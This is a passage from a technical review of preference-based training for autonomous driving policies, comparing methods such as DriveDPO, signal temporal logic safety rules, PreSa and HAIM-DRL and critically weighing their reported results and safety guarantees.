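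Shang and colleagues use this formula to make preference pairs for DriveDPO. They first train a policy to match a mixture of the PDM score and closeness to the human driver's path. The policy then proposes 1,024 trajectories per scene. The preferred trajectory is the one with the best combined score, and the rejected one is the closest to the human path among those with a PDM score below 0.3. Each pair therefore contrasts good driving with driving that looks human but is dangerous.

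The choice of pairs mattered, as the choice of questions does with people. DPO raised the PDM score from 88.8 to 89.3 when the rejected trajectory was the worst one, and to 90.0 when it was the deceptive one. Human driving also remained useful as an example. Before DPO, a policy that learned only from the rules scored 87.2, compared with 88.8 for one that learned from both the rules and human driving. The rules-only policy drove more aggressively, making more progress but causing more collisions.

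Comparing only two of 1,024 trajectories discards most of the information. EMPlan uses a related method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which doesn't require pairs. The rules label each trajectory as desirable, undesirable or in between. Training then pushes the implied reward, ln(π/π_ref), above the middle group's average for desirable trajectories and below it for undesirable ones. Chen and colleagues add up the logarithms of the rule scores instead of the scores, so good progress can't make up for a near-certain collision.

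This fine-tuning raised EMPlan's PDM score from 88.3 to 89.6. Every fine-tuned version also learned directly from the rule scores, so it is unclear how much the good and bad labels contributed. Both groups measured success mainly with the same formula that supplied the preferences. Both acknowledge that their methods depend on a simulator, and Shang and colleagues add that a fixed formula can't capture every risk.

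### What rules and models miss

One way to test a rule is to check whether people agree with it. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored trained human drivers with an extended version of the PDM score. The drivers averaged about 90 out of 100, losing points mainly for lane keeping and progress. The lane-keeping rule penalises drivers who are more than half a metre off centre for over two seconds, even if they are making room for a stopped vehicle. The progress rule compares the driver with an automatic planner that doesn't account for the social context.

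The researchers built 5,730 pairs around these disagreements, each with the human driver's trajectory and an alternative. The labels have three sources:

- The paper's main author labelled the 1,166 test pairs.
- In 2,626 training pairs about lane keeping and progress, the researchers assumed that the human's trajectory was better, since the author had preferred it in 92% of such test pairs.
- In the other 1,938 training pairs, which differ only in progress, GPT-5 chose. It had agreed with the author on 82% of test pairs.

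A vision-language model trained on these labels agreed with the author 76% of the time. Always picking the human driver's trajectory would have given 78% agreement, but the model wasn't told which trajectory was the human's. The result shows that a model can learn some of the context that rules miss, although this model learned largely one person's standard.

Such details are easily lost when others reuse the labels. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the same test labels as GPT-4's choices with human verification. For the paper's own labels, annotators watched human driving that had scored badly under the rules and answered whether it was reasonable in context. They labelled 33,577 two-second clips and judged the driving unreasonable in only 15%. Because the researchers had looked for low scores, the remaining 85% is not an estimate of how often the rules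 are wrong in ordinary traffic.

Sun and colleagues then tested how often different judges score a reasonable clip above an unreasonable one, where guessing gives 50%. The extended PDM score did so 58% of the time, and GPT-5.4, when asked for a score directly, did so 49% of the time. A smaller model reached 79%. It only decides which rules apply in the scene, and the rules then measure the driving. For example, it can ignore lane keeping when the car has to pass an obstacle. A capable general model therefore can't be assumed to judge driving well without training.

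There is still a strong case for automatic labels. Shang and colleagues could score 1,024 trajectories per scene, while Waymo's raters scored three. A formula also gives the same answer every time and can compare two paths too similar for a person to tell apart. It needs the exact positions of everything in the scene, which a car doesn't have, but its labels can be used to train a policy that sees only images to make similar choices. Replacing human raters with a formula loses little when judging collisions and leaving the road, because people hardly disagree about those.

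But a label from a rule contains only the information about people that the engineers put into the rule. The PDM score gives progress and time to collision equal weight, much like the balanced person in the lorry example, so a hurried passenger and a cautious one would both get that person's driving. Labelling more pairs can't correct this, nor can it correct a systematic bias in a model's judgments. Random mistakes tend to average out over thousands of scenes, but a model that always rates the bolder manoeuvre higher trains the policy to drive boldly.

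None of these label sources shows what a particular passenger wants, though the original purpose of querying people was to find that out. Unlike most recent systems, *Drive My Way* adapts to individual habits.

### Training with neither human paths nor answers

The carmaker Xiaomi's *DriveZero* (September 2026) describes a policy trained without human judgments of driving, except those in a hand-written reward. The policy starts from random behaviour and learns by PPO in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. Recorded drives supply the scenes and destinations, but the policy does not copy the recorded driving. The reward includes penalties for serious events such as collisions, a bonus for reaching the goal, and a product of six scores for safety, compliance and comfort. The product is high only if all six scores are high.

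This policy receives the exact positions of other vehicles as input. The researchers used its trajectories to train a second policy that uses only cameras. The camera policy reached a PDM score of 95.3, above the human drivers' 94.8.

A system can beat the human score only by making more progress. The human drivers had perfect scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and 99.9 for comfort, but 87.5 for progress. Song and colleagues found rules least reliable for judging progress. When two trajectories differed only in progress, their annotator preferred the slower human one 60% of the time. DriveZero also learned to rank its candidate trajectories by the benchmark's own score. Its result shows that a policy can do very well on such rules without copying people, but not that passengers would prefer its driving.

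### What developers report about real cars

There is little public evidence that cars on the road use policies trained on preferences. The studies with Waymo and Li Auto staff tested policies on recorded scenes, and neither group reports using its method in the company's vehicles. Yang and colleagues find that only a few refined policies of any kind have been tested in real vehicles, and these tests are hard to compare because the cars, sensors and routes differ. Xiaomi's team makes the clearest statement about deployment, saying that they use a version of DriveZero's simulated training for real-world driving. In that version, copies of the policy also control some of the surrounding cars, because traffic that follows rules or recordings does not respond as real drivers do.

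## Keeping learned preferences within safety limits

In most of the reward functions described so far, clearance is a feature like any other, so enough progress can make up for too little clearance. Suppose a clearance of 0 means the cars touch. For the hurried person in the lorry example, whose weights are 0.8 for progress and 0.2 for clearance, overtaking scores 0.76. A manoeuvre with a progress of 1 and a clearance of 0 scores 0.80, so a planner choosing between the two would pick the one in which the cars touch.

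The hurried person presumably doesn't want this, but the learner couldn't have inferred that from answers about overtaking or following. Engineers can add a feature for collisions, but it helps only if some of the clips show them. Even then, the logistic model assigns a collision a finite penalty. If the person mistakenly picks the collision in one of 20 otherwise equal pairs, a learner with a β of 5 infers a penalty of 0.59 (ln 19 / 5). An extra 0.74 of progress would outweigh it.

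People who answer in favour of breaking a rule sometimes mean it. Drivers sometimes prefer to roll past a stop sign rather than stop completely, and one participant in Bıyık and Sadigh's batch study preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The rule score behind DriveDPO is multiplied by zero if the car causes a collision, but a reward function fitted to people's answers has no such factor unless somebody adds it. Engineers can set safety limits in advance and use people's answers only to choose how the car drives within them, or a program can try to learn the limits from people too.

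### Traffic rules as formulas

In *A Preference Learning Approach to Develop Safe and Personalizable Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues set the limits in advance by writing traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing quantities that change over time, such as a car's position and speed. A formula joins simple conditions with words such as "and", "not", "always" and "eventually". Their stop-sign rule requires the car to stop before the sign, stay there until the end of the clip, and never reverse.

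Each formula also gives a number, called robustness, for how comfortably a trajectory satisfies it:

- A simple condition gives its margin. If the limit on braking is 6 m/s² and the car brakes at 4, the margin is 2.
- "And" takes the smallest of the margins it joins, and "or" takes the largest.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

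A positive result means the trajectory complies with the rule, and a negative result means it breaks the rule. To represent different preferences, the method multiplies the margins by positive weights before taking the smallest or largest. The weights can vary by condition and by moment.

The example below uses invented numbers and a simplified stop-sign rule that the car must stop before the line and never brake harder than 6 m/s². The last column shows an ordinary weighted sum of the same two margins for comparison.

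| Car's behaviour | Distance left before the line (m) | Braking margin (m/s²) | Robustness, equal weights | Robustness, braking weight 0.25 | Weighted sum, braking weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes gently, stops near the line | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Brakes firmly, stops well short | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Brakes very gently, stops past the line | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 9.5 |

The firm stop scores highest when the weights are equal, but the gentle stop scores highest when the braking weight is 0.25. Lowering the weight makes braking matter more because "and" takes the smallest weighted score, so people can't easily read a passenger's priorities from the weights.

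No positive weights can make the third car win. Its distance margin stays negative under any positive weight, and a better braking margin can't raise the smaller of the two above zero. In the weighted sum, however, very gentle braking makes up for stopping past the line. Karagulle and colleagues' proof generalises this argument. Positive weights never change the sign of a margin, and the sign of the final number depends only on the signs of the margins. The weights therefore affect how compliant trajectories rank, but not which trajectories comply.

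A car that has halted satisfies "speed equals zero" with no margin, so the researchers treat this condition as yes or no. A car that never halts scores minus infinity, so a rolling stop ranks last however much the passenger likes it.

The last step is to find weights that give the preferred clip the higher score in as many of a person's comparisons as possible. This count changes in jumps, so there is no slope to guide a search, and the simplest approach is to draw 1,000 sets of weights at random and keep the best. If someone prefers a rule-breaking clip to a compliant one, no weights can reproduce that answer, and the method fits the others as well as it can.

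### Do the formulas capture what people like?

Karagulle and colleagues first tested this with a car approaching a stop sign and a car approaching a pedestrian on a crossing. For each scenario they simulated 100 compliant trajectories and formed 50 pairs, and four people chose between the clips in each pair. The program learned from 35 of each person's answers and predicted the other 15.

The formula-based method predicted 71% of the answers correctly for the stop sign and 81% for the crossing. The figures were 58% and 78% for a standard logistic model, and 66% and 80% for a support vector machine, another common classifier. With four people per scenario, most of these differences are too small to mean much. The comparison also favours the formulas, because the two standard methods did not receive driving features such as speed or clearance. Their input was a Fourier transform of the recorded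 signals, which describes the signals as a mixture of frequencies.

The safety test gave a much clearer result. The researchers paired compliant stop-sign trajectories with 100 that broke the rule and checked which one each method ranked higher. When trained only on compliant clips, the standard methods ranked the compliant trajectory higher in just 17% and 15% of pairs. Guessing would have given 50%, so these models had learned to favor violations. Perhaps the violating cars showed more of a quality that people had liked in the compliant clips, such as a smooth approach.

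Adding 50 pairs with violations to the training data raised the figures to 94% and 98%. The standard methods can learn most of the rule from examples, but they still sometimes rank a violation higher. The temporal-logic method scored 100% with either training set. The proof guarantees this score because the same formula defined what counted as a violation, so the score is not experimental evidence for the method.

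Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues say that fifty pairs could overwhelm participants, so their 2024 follow-up study, *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, chose the questions actively. It uses the robustness number as the score in the logistic choice model. The program keeps a probability distribution over a random sample of weights and asks the question with the highest information gain. It stops after 12 questions, or earlier if one set of weights reaches a probability of 99%.

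Professional racing drivers recorded 17 compliant trajectories for each of two scenarios, a stop sign with a pedestrian crossing and a motorway overtake. Eleven people then compared replays in a driving simulator, which gave 21 usable sets of answers. The learned weights matched 94% of the answers used to learn them. Participants also answered three new questions per scenario, which compared the program's top-ranked trajectory with the lowest-ranked one, the middle one and a random one. The weights matched 79% of these answers, or about 50 of 63.

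Agreement rose to 86% in the 17 cases where the program had reached its 99% threshold. In the other four cases, the figures imply about 6 correct predictions out of 12, no better than guessing. A carmaker could use the threshold to decide when to fall back on a default driving style. However, the new questions were fairly easy because the top-ranked trajectory was always one of the two options.

The study compared its well-chosen questions only with random ones, and only simulated people answered those. Learning the simulated people's preferences took a median of 10 well-chosen questions per scenario, compared with about 25 random ones. The study didn't compare the formulas with an ordinary reward function, so it doesn't show whether they predict people's answers better.

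### What the guarantee assumes

The proof shows that a compliant trajectory always scores higher than one that breaks the rule. This protects people only if the rule covers what is dangerous. In the 2024 study, the overtaking rule requires a distance of at least 2 metres from the vehicle being overtaken, and a few conditions that every completed safe overtake meets. It does not cover any other vehicle, so in the lorry example, pulling out right in front of the car approaching in the faster lane would count as compliant.

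The car also has to measure its surroundings accurately. One trajectory in the study ranked fourth out of 17 for one participant, but when Karagulle and colleagues added a little random noise to its signals, it broke the rule and dropped to last place. They present this as an advantage, because the method responds to small violations. But an equally small measurement error could make a real violation look compliant.

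The studies ranked recorded clips, in which the pedestrian's whole path is known. A planner has to rank trajectories before they happen, using a prediction of the pedestrian's path, so a plan with a positive score can still break the rule if the pedestrian walks faster than predicted.

The guarantee does not cover situations in which every available trajectory breaks a rule. Suppose the car in the stop-sign example can either stop half a metre past the line or stop in time by braking at 7 m/s², which is 1 over the limit. With equal weights, these options score −0.5 and −1, so the car crosses the line. With a braking weight of 0.25, they score −0.5 and −0.25, so it brakes too hard. The passenger's weights determine which rule the car breaks, although the program learned them from comparisons between safe stops. Engineers would probably want a separate order of priority for emergencies.

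A planner could get the same guarantee more simply by discarding every trajectory that breaks a rule and ranking the rest with any learned reward function. The main reason to prefer a weighted formula is that control software could use it directly to generate driving that follows the rules and that the passenger likes. Karagulle and colleagues designed their method for this purpose but left connecting it to a controller for future work.

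### Adjusting style without relearning how to drive

Some driving systems from 2025 separate a passenger's style from the car's core driving without formal rules. *RESPOND* puts a driver's stored requests first only when the overall risk is low, so a request to accelerate should have no effect in a dangerous scene. *Drive As You Like* uses four preset strategies, which limits how well the car can suit a passenger. However, engineers could test all four before anybody rides with them, while they could not test every setting of weights that can take any value.

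Li and colleagues' TrajHF separates the two less strictly. Its loss penalizes the policy for departing from the original driving but doesn't limit how far it can depart, so a strong enough style reward can still pull the car away from careful driving. None of these designs has a proof of safety. *RESPOND* depends on an accurate risk estimate, and TrajHF depends on the original policy already being safe.

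### Asking about safety separately

Engineers can't write a formula for every danger, but people often recognise danger when they see it. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) therefore ask people two kinds of question in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*. For each pair of clips, a person says which one does the task better. In a separate session, they label each clip as safe or unsafe. This way, an unsafe clip can be judged better at the task without teaching the car that its danger was acceptable.

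Their method, PreSa, trains a policy directly on both kinds of answer. It begins by imitating all the clips, which gives a reference policy. As in DPO, a clip then gets a high score if training has made its actions more probable than they were under the reference policy. PreSa turns this score into a probability that the clip is safe:

P(safe) = σ(score of the clip − average score of all clips)

where σ is the logistic curve. The policy fits the safety labels well if it makes safe clips more probable and unsafe clips less probable, compared with the average. Training improves the fit to the comparisons under the condition that

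average probability of the correct safety label ≥ δ

with δ set at 0.9 or 0.95 in most of the experiments. While the policy falls short of δ, a penalty for the shortfall keeps growing.

Because the condition applies to the average, individual clips can fall below δ. If the policy assigns the correct label a probability of 0.99 on nine clips and 0.10 on a tenth, the average is 0.901, which satisfies a δ of 0.9. The tenth clip could show an unsafe manoeuvre that the policy has become more likely to perform.

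Gong and colleagues tested PreSa with people on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn, where the car had to reach its destination as fast as possible without colliding. They compared it with other methods. One learned from "general preferences", in which people weighed speed and safety in a single answer. Another, adapted from a method for language models, first learned separate models of reward and danger and then used them to train a policy. People judged the driving without knowing which method had produced it.

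| Method | Safe at the intersection | Safe in the U-turn | Task quality relative to PreSa |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa, with separate answers | 87% | 83% | 1.00 |
| General preferences | 80% | 73% | 0.91 |
| Separate models of reward and danger | 70% | 55% | 0.87 |

Separate questions seem to help, but the evidence is limited. Each method was probably judged on about 30 trajectories per task, so the gap between the first two rows at the intersection is about two trajectories. PreSa also learned from three answers per pair (one comparison and two safety labels), while the general-preference policy learned from one. Some of PreSa's advantage may therefore come from having more answers rather than from separating the questions. People still judged about one in seven of PreSa's trajectories unsafe.

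With simulated answers, PreSa kept the average danger within the set limit in all nine tasks from the driving simulator MetaDrive. It exceeded the limit in 7 of 29 other robot tasks, so the condition on the labels does not reliably keep the policy within the limit.

The researchers also tried removing comparisons in which the preferred clip was unsafe, or both clips were. In eight robot tasks, this more than doubled the policy's average danger and nearly eliminated the reward. Comparisons between dangerous clips evidently contain useful information about how to do the task.

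Gong and colleagues prove that the average fit to the safety labels in the training data will be close to the average fit on new clips, with an error that shrinks as the number of training clips grows. For 10,000 clips and 95% confidence, one part of the error is about 0.014, and the other depends on how flexible the policy is. They conclude that a policy that looks safe on the data will, with high confidence, stay safe when deployed.

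This conclusion doesn't follow from the proof, which assumes that new clips come from the same source as the old ones. A trained policy can reach situations unlike any in the data, as Tien and colleagues' robots did. The theorem shows that the policy has learned to tell safe clips from unsafe ones, but only tests can measure how safely it drives.

### Safety limits that a crowd has in common

Safety labels take people extra work, and most existing comparison datasets don't have them. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, from May 2026, looks for safety limits in ordinary comparisons from many users. It assumes that people want different things but mostly agree on what is unsafe, so it models each user's reward as the sum of a personal part and a shared part. The shared part subtracts a penalty K for every unsafe action.

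If the penalty K is large enough, every user will prefer any safe trajectory to any unsafe one. Suppose a clip lasts five steps and the personal reward lies between −1 and 1 per step. An unsafe clip can earn at most 5 before the penalty, and a safe clip earns at least −5, so any penalty above 10 is enough. Qian Lin and Daniel Brown prove that a single reward function learned from unlimited answers will then rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

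That reward function also reflects the preferences of whoever answered most often. If most of the comparisons come from people who like driving slowly, a car trained on the result will avoid danger but also drive slowly, even if its new task requires speed. Lin and Brown instead learn a set of skills, each a policy that suits one kind of user. For a new task, a second policy selects which skill to use at each moment and is trained only to do the task well. Since every skill avoids what the people who answered consider unsafe, any combination of skills should too.

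They prove that the combination is safe if every skill is optimal for its kind of user. If the skills are imperfect, the expected number of violations is at most

m × δ / K

where m is the number of times a skill is used in one trajectory and δ is now the largest shortfall in reward of any skill. The condition on the skills is demanding. A hurried skill might hand over to a gentle one at a speed from which only hard braking can stop the car in time. An optimal gentle skill would brake hard, but one that had learned only from gentle driving might not.

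In six simulated robot tasks, the method caused 2 to 3% as many safety violations as a policy trained on the task alone, and it earned 92 to 93% of the reward of a method given the true safety rule. When one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others, the method's results hardly changed. Adding the single learned reward function to the task reward worked noticeably worse in that case. But a program simulated all the users, and none of the tasks involved road traffic.

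These simulated users were also designed to agree on safety, while real drivers disagree about rolling stops, speeding and following distances. If a large share of drivers favour rolling stops in their answers, nothing in the method would require a full stop. Careless answers are also a problem. When the researchers reversed some answers at random, the policies performed their tasks about as well as before but became less safe, so a developer who watched only task performance would miss the change.

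### Asking about imagined danger

Animated queries like those in the Driver test problem can show people dangerous manoeuvres safely, but they need a hand-programmed simulator. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), which uses a learned simulator instead.

ReQueST first uses old recordings to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then uses this model to construct imaginary trajectories, choosing those for which a person's feedback should be most informative. The person judges them, the program updates its reward model, and the cycle repeats. A car could learn this way, without ever coming close to a cyclist, that people object to driving into one.

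*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses. First, constructing each batch of trajectories takes a lot of computing, so the person has to stay available through a long process. Second, safety is ensured only during learning, so once the system is in use, it can still enter any dangerous situation that the reward model failed to capture.

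The DROPJ method, published in July 2026, has a person create the imaginary trajectories by driving in the learned simulator for a few minutes, as in a video game, and deliberately driving badly some of the time. The program cuts these drives into short clips and shows them in pairs. The person marks each clip as safe or unsafe, then chooses the one they prefer only if both are safe.

The reason for a choice, which the researchers call a justification, determines how strongly the learner treats it. When one clip is safe and the other is not, the learner's target probability for the safe clip might be 1. When both are safe, the target for the preferred clip might be 0.75. In the logistic model, a target probability μ corresponds to a gap in score of

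ln(μ / (1 − μ))

which is 1.1 for a target of 0.75 and has no upper limit for a target of 1. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between safe and unsafe clips but stops at a moderate gap for ordinary preferences. In a version with several dangers, engineers can give a crash a higher target than a pothole, and a pothole a higher target than driving on grass.

Kazantzidis and colleagues prove that when a reward model rates two clips equally, a safety answer has a stronger effect on its training than an ordinary one, twice as strong with targets of 1 and 0.75. This gives safety more influence but does not make it a limit, so the proof does not establish their theorem that reward models trained in this way put safety before other goals. With a safety target of 0.95, for example, the reward gap would be 2.9, and three ordinary advantages of 1.1 each would outweigh it. In the version with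 a single kind of danger, the model also treats two unsafe clips as equally good, so it can't learn that brushing the kerb is better than driving along the grass.

The researchers tested DROPJ with real users on a top-down racing game, including a harder version with potholes and other cars. Justifications could make the driving significantly safer, or reduce the dangers the user had ranked as most serious, sometimes at the expense of speed or other aspects of safety. These results are empirical and not guaranteed, and they depend on how well the learned simulator matches the real environment.

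A simulator trained only on careful driving may predict crashes badly. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore recommend including past failures in its training recordings, or staging mild ones, such as a vehicle gently stopping against foam barriers. The other cars in their harder game follow a script, but on a real road the simulator would also need to learn how human drivers react in the last seconds before a collision, and recordings of such reactions are rare.

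## Preference-trained cars among human drivers

In the lorry example, the clearance for overtaking treats the approaching car's movements as already known. When automated cars share the road with human drivers, those movements depend on what a human decides to do. Suppose the automated car pulls out 30 metres ahead of a car that is 10 m/s faster, and then holds its speed. If the other driver starts to brake after one second, 2.5 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. After two seconds, the driver has to brake hard, at 5 m/s². If the driver waits three seconds, the cars collide. The automated car's trajectory is the same in all three cases, so a score computed from that trajectory alone can't distinguish them.

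Many of the query clips described so far avoid this problem by fixing the other car's path in advance, but this can mislead people about how safe a merge is. A reckless merge looks comfortable if the other car happens to slow down at the right moment. If the other car never slows down, an ordinary merge that any attentive driver would allow for ends in a crash, and the learned reward may favor a larger gap than the person wants.

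*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) describes planners that predict how human drivers would respond to each possible manoeuvre and use those predictions to choose one. Sadigh and colleagues developed one of the most influential. Engineers could give such a planner a reward function learned from queries, but the reward would need a feature for the effect on the other driver, such as how hard they have to brake. The people answering the queries would also have to see clips in which that feature varies.

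### A game without the other drivers

Basu's thesis describes learning from queries as a two-player game between the car and its user, not between the car and other drivers. The moves are the car's questions and the user's answers. Each player has a reward function, but the car can't observe the user's.

Solving this game fully would mean finding the best strategy for each player, given the other's. Basu notes that this is computationally intractable and that people don't make everyday decisions that way. If the two rewards differ, there can also be several equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing theirs alone. Basu therefore makes some simplifications:

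- The car's reward is the same as the user's.
- The user picks the answer that suits their own weights, with occasional mistakes, and does not plan ahead.
- The user doesn't know how the car chooses its questions, so they don't try to steer or teach it.
- The car chooses one question at a time and stops after a fixed number that people can answer reliably.

Basu concludes that the shared reward leaves a single equilibrium, but games with a shared reward can have more than one. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a collision, and "both keep left" and "both keep right" are each an equilibrium. The problem becomes tractable mainly because the choice model fixes how the user answers, so only the car has a strategy to choose.

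The game does not include other road users as players. Basu allows that their behaviour can change what the user wants, as when a rude driver makes a passenger impatient, but treats their trajectories as part of the situation in which the car queries the user. To cover mixed traffic, the game would need at least one more player, the other driver, who would not share the passenger's reward.

### Training a car to change lanes

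In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained policies on people's preferences in the traffic simulator SUMO, partly because of the human drivers around the car. They report that 57% of accidents involving automated cars in California's road tests were rear-end collisions by human drivers, which they attribute to the difference between how automated cars and people behave. A car that changes lanes as people do should be easier for other drivers to predict.

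They began by training a policy with PPO on a hand-written reward. At each step, the policy could move left, move right, stay in its lane, accelerate or brake. It earned up to 1 for speed, and lost 1 for a lane change and 10 for a collision. They then adapted it to people's preferences:

1. They let the policy drive and collected 6,000 sets of animated clips, each lasting 5 or 8 seconds depending on the scenario.
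2. They showed raters randomly drawn pairs. Some raters preferred conservative lane changes and others preferred aggressive ones. Raters could skip a pair that they couldn't compare.
3. They trained a reward model for each style, using a small LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time.
4. They trained the policy further with PPO, using the learned reward instead of the hand-written one. To keep the policy from changing too much, they froze the layers that interpret the traffic and adjusted only the last two.

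This produced a conservative policy and an aggressive one. The paper does not give the number of raters.

Aggressive raters preferred to change lanes less than 40 metres from the vehicle ahead in over 85% of cases, while conservative raters preferred to do so at more than 40 metres in over 90%. Wang and colleagues therefore used 40 metres as the dividing line. They ran each policy 1,000 times in each of two scenarios.

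In one scenario, the car entered a 600-metre urban road with a 70 km/h limit at 40 km/h, and a vehicle was parked in its lane 180 metres from the entrance. In the other, it drove among moving vehicles on a one-kilometre road with a 120 km/h limit. The table compares the new policies with the original one.

| Scenario | Aggressive policy: lane changes within 40 m | Conservative policy: lane changes beyond 40 m |
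|---|---|---|
| Parked vehicle | Up 49.1% | Up 6.7% |
| Moving traffic | Up 27.4% | Up 35.5% |

It is unclear from the paper whether these increases are relative or in percentage points. Either way, both policies moved in the direction their raters wanted, although the pairs were random and nobody wrote a formula for "aggressive". The aggressive policy also changed lanes later than the others in both scenarios.

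However, the researchers did not ask the raters whether they liked the resulting driving. Distance is also an incomplete measure of style, because a 40-metre gap leaves different amounts of time in the two scenarios. A car doing 70 km/h would hit a parked vehicle 40 metres ahead in 2.1 seconds, while a car doing 120 km/h would take 3.0 seconds to close the same gap to a vehicle doing 72 km/h.

### Was the lane-changing car safe?

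Wang and colleagues do not report how often any of the policies collided, though they could presumably have counted collisions with the parked vehicle, since these ended the run. It is therefore unknown whether training on preferences made the car more dangerous. Several details of the study suggest that it could have, but this is only an inference from the design.

The learned reward may contain little information about collisions, which the reward it replaced penalised explicitly. Raters tended not to label clips with abnormal lane changes or potential collisions, and the researchers left unlabelled pairs out of the training data. If the reward model was trained on few near-collisions, it had little training signal for scoring them low. However, the frozen layers may have preserved some of the original policy's cautious behaviour.

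The simulated traffic was also easy to drive in. A separate car-following model, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), kept vehicles from running into the one ahead. It sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap in front and how fast that gap is closing. A low collision rate, had the researchers reported one, would have been partly due to this model. The other vehicles stayed in their lanes, so none moved into a gap the automated car was about to use.

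Perhaps the biggest limitation is that the policy could not observe individual vehicles behind the car. Its inputs included the nearest vehicle ahead in its own lane and each adjacent lane, and the average speed and number of vehicles in each lane. In the lorry example, such a policy could not tell whether the approaching car was 30 metres back or 100. The experiment would seldom have exposed this weakness, because the other vehicles drove at no more than 72 km/h while the automated car was meant to drive at 80 to 120.

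Counting collisions would be a useful start, but 1,000 runs are too few to establish that a car is safe. Even with no collisions, the researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the collision rate was below about 0.3% per run. The study also didn't test whether people find the car easier to predict, because no human driver shared the road with it.

### Takeovers and the traffic behind

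In *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), an experienced driver sat at a steering wheel during training, watched a simulated car drive, and took over when it was about to do something dangerous. Training also penalised the policy for disturbing the traffic behind the car.

Their method learns from human takeovers instead of a reward function. Each takeover works like a preference pair, with the human's action as the better one. Training raises the estimated value of the human's action, lowers that of the car's rejected action, and passes these values back to earlier situations. The car also receives a penalty for causing a takeover, which is larger when the two actions differ more. When the researchers removed this penalty, the policy learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road, because takeovers had raised its estimated values. It reached its destination in only 2% of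 tests.

For the traffic behind, a program uses the IDM to predict how the car's action will affect the average speed of the vehicles following it:

disturbance cost = 1 − exp(−change in followers' average speed)

The cost applies only when the car's acceleration crosses a threshold. As printed, the formula gives a positive cost when the followers speed up and a negative one when they slow down, so Huang and colleagues presumably meant to use the size of the change. A change of 2 m/s would then give a cost of 0.86.

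Training took about 65 minutes, with the human driving for about a quarter of the steps. It involved around 30 collisions, compared with roughly 2,000 or more for methods that learned by trial and error. On new roads, the policy reached its destination in 85% of tests, compared with 83% for an earlier takeover method that ignored the traffic behind. The rate of abrupt actions fell from 3.8% to 2.3%. (The paper also gives the 2.3% figure as 0.23%, but its text supports 2.3%.) Removing only the disturbance cost raised the rate to 3.5%, so this cost seems to account for most of the improvement.

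The finished policy averaged 0.76 collisions per test drive, including collisions with traffic cones and warning triangles, while the human expert who taught it averaged 0.03. The earlier takeover method averaged 0.78, so driving more smoothly for the sake of others did not make the car noticeably safer. In a second simulator, CARLA, where the policy had less training, it reached its destination in only 38% of tests.

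The benefit to other drivers is also partly assumed. The automated car takes the abrupt actions, and the following vehicles all use the same car-following model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this model omits multiple lanes and differences between drivers.

### Counting the driver behind

A car-following controller from 2024 includes the next driver's safety in the reward itself. Wen, Zheng and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control*, consider three vehicles in a single lane, with an automated car between two human drivers. Their reward function has four terms. Two concern the automated car, and two concern the driver behind it:

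R = w₁ × control (car) + w₂ × control (follower) + w₃ × stability (car) + w₄ × stability (follower)

The control terms penalise a car for keeping a gap other than 1.5 seconds to the vehicle ahead and for driving at a different speed from that vehicle. The stability terms penalise strong or abruptly changing acceleration.

Although the method is "preference-based", a rule replaces the human answers in the experiments. It selects whichever of two trajectories has an average time gap closer to 1.5 seconds. The program chooses informative pairs by volume removal and infers the weights from the comparisons with Bayes' rule. The time-gap rule does not compare the two drivers' interests, so it can hardly reveal how much the follower should matter. The follower counts because the researchers included that driver in the reward function and required all four weights to be positive.

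Wen and colleagues simulated the follower by using inverse reinforcement learning on recordings from Waymo's cars. The recordings included 253 cases of a human following an automated car and 1,301 of a human following another human. People left a slightly shorter gap behind automated cars, averaging 0.91 seconds compared with 0.99 behind human drivers, so the researchers trained a separate model for each type of lead car.

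They compared their controller with three that ignored the follower. The table shows how often a vehicle would have hit the one ahead in less than three seconds if both had kept their speeds. NGSIM is a second set of recorded traffic, which they used only for testing.

| Controller | Follower, Waymo data | Follower, NGSIM data | Automated car, NGSIM data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the follower | 2.69% | 1.67% | 1.79% |
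| Ignores the follower, learned weights | 8.19% | 7.23% | 0.78% |
| Ignores the follower, equal weights | 7.32% | 7.98% | 1.04% |
| Conventional adaptive cruise control | 7.80% | 9.96% | 0.98% |

When the automated car took the driver behind it into account, that driver's risk fell greatly and average speeds barely changed. On the Waymo data, the automated car was never within three seconds of a collision under any of the controllers. On the NGSIM data, it was that close to a collision more often when it took the driver behind into account. The numbers are small, but protecting that driver may shift some risk to the automated car's passenger.

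These results depend on how the simulated follower drives. When the researchers replaced the follower with their model of a human following another human, the follower's measured risk on the Waymo data rose from 2.69% to 18.29%, even though the two models came from the same recordings and differed only slightly in their average gap. A favourable result with one simulated driver is therefore weak evidence about the range of real ones. Wen and colleagues similarly warn that a controller may perform poorly if its developers misjudge how people respond to automated cars.

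### Whose answers should count?

Querying passengers would not necessarily have produced a controller that accounts for the driver behind. Mo and colleagues' system, for example, accounts only for the passenger's ride. For a simulated passenger whose mood depends entirely on speed, it put 87% to 98% of the weight on speed.

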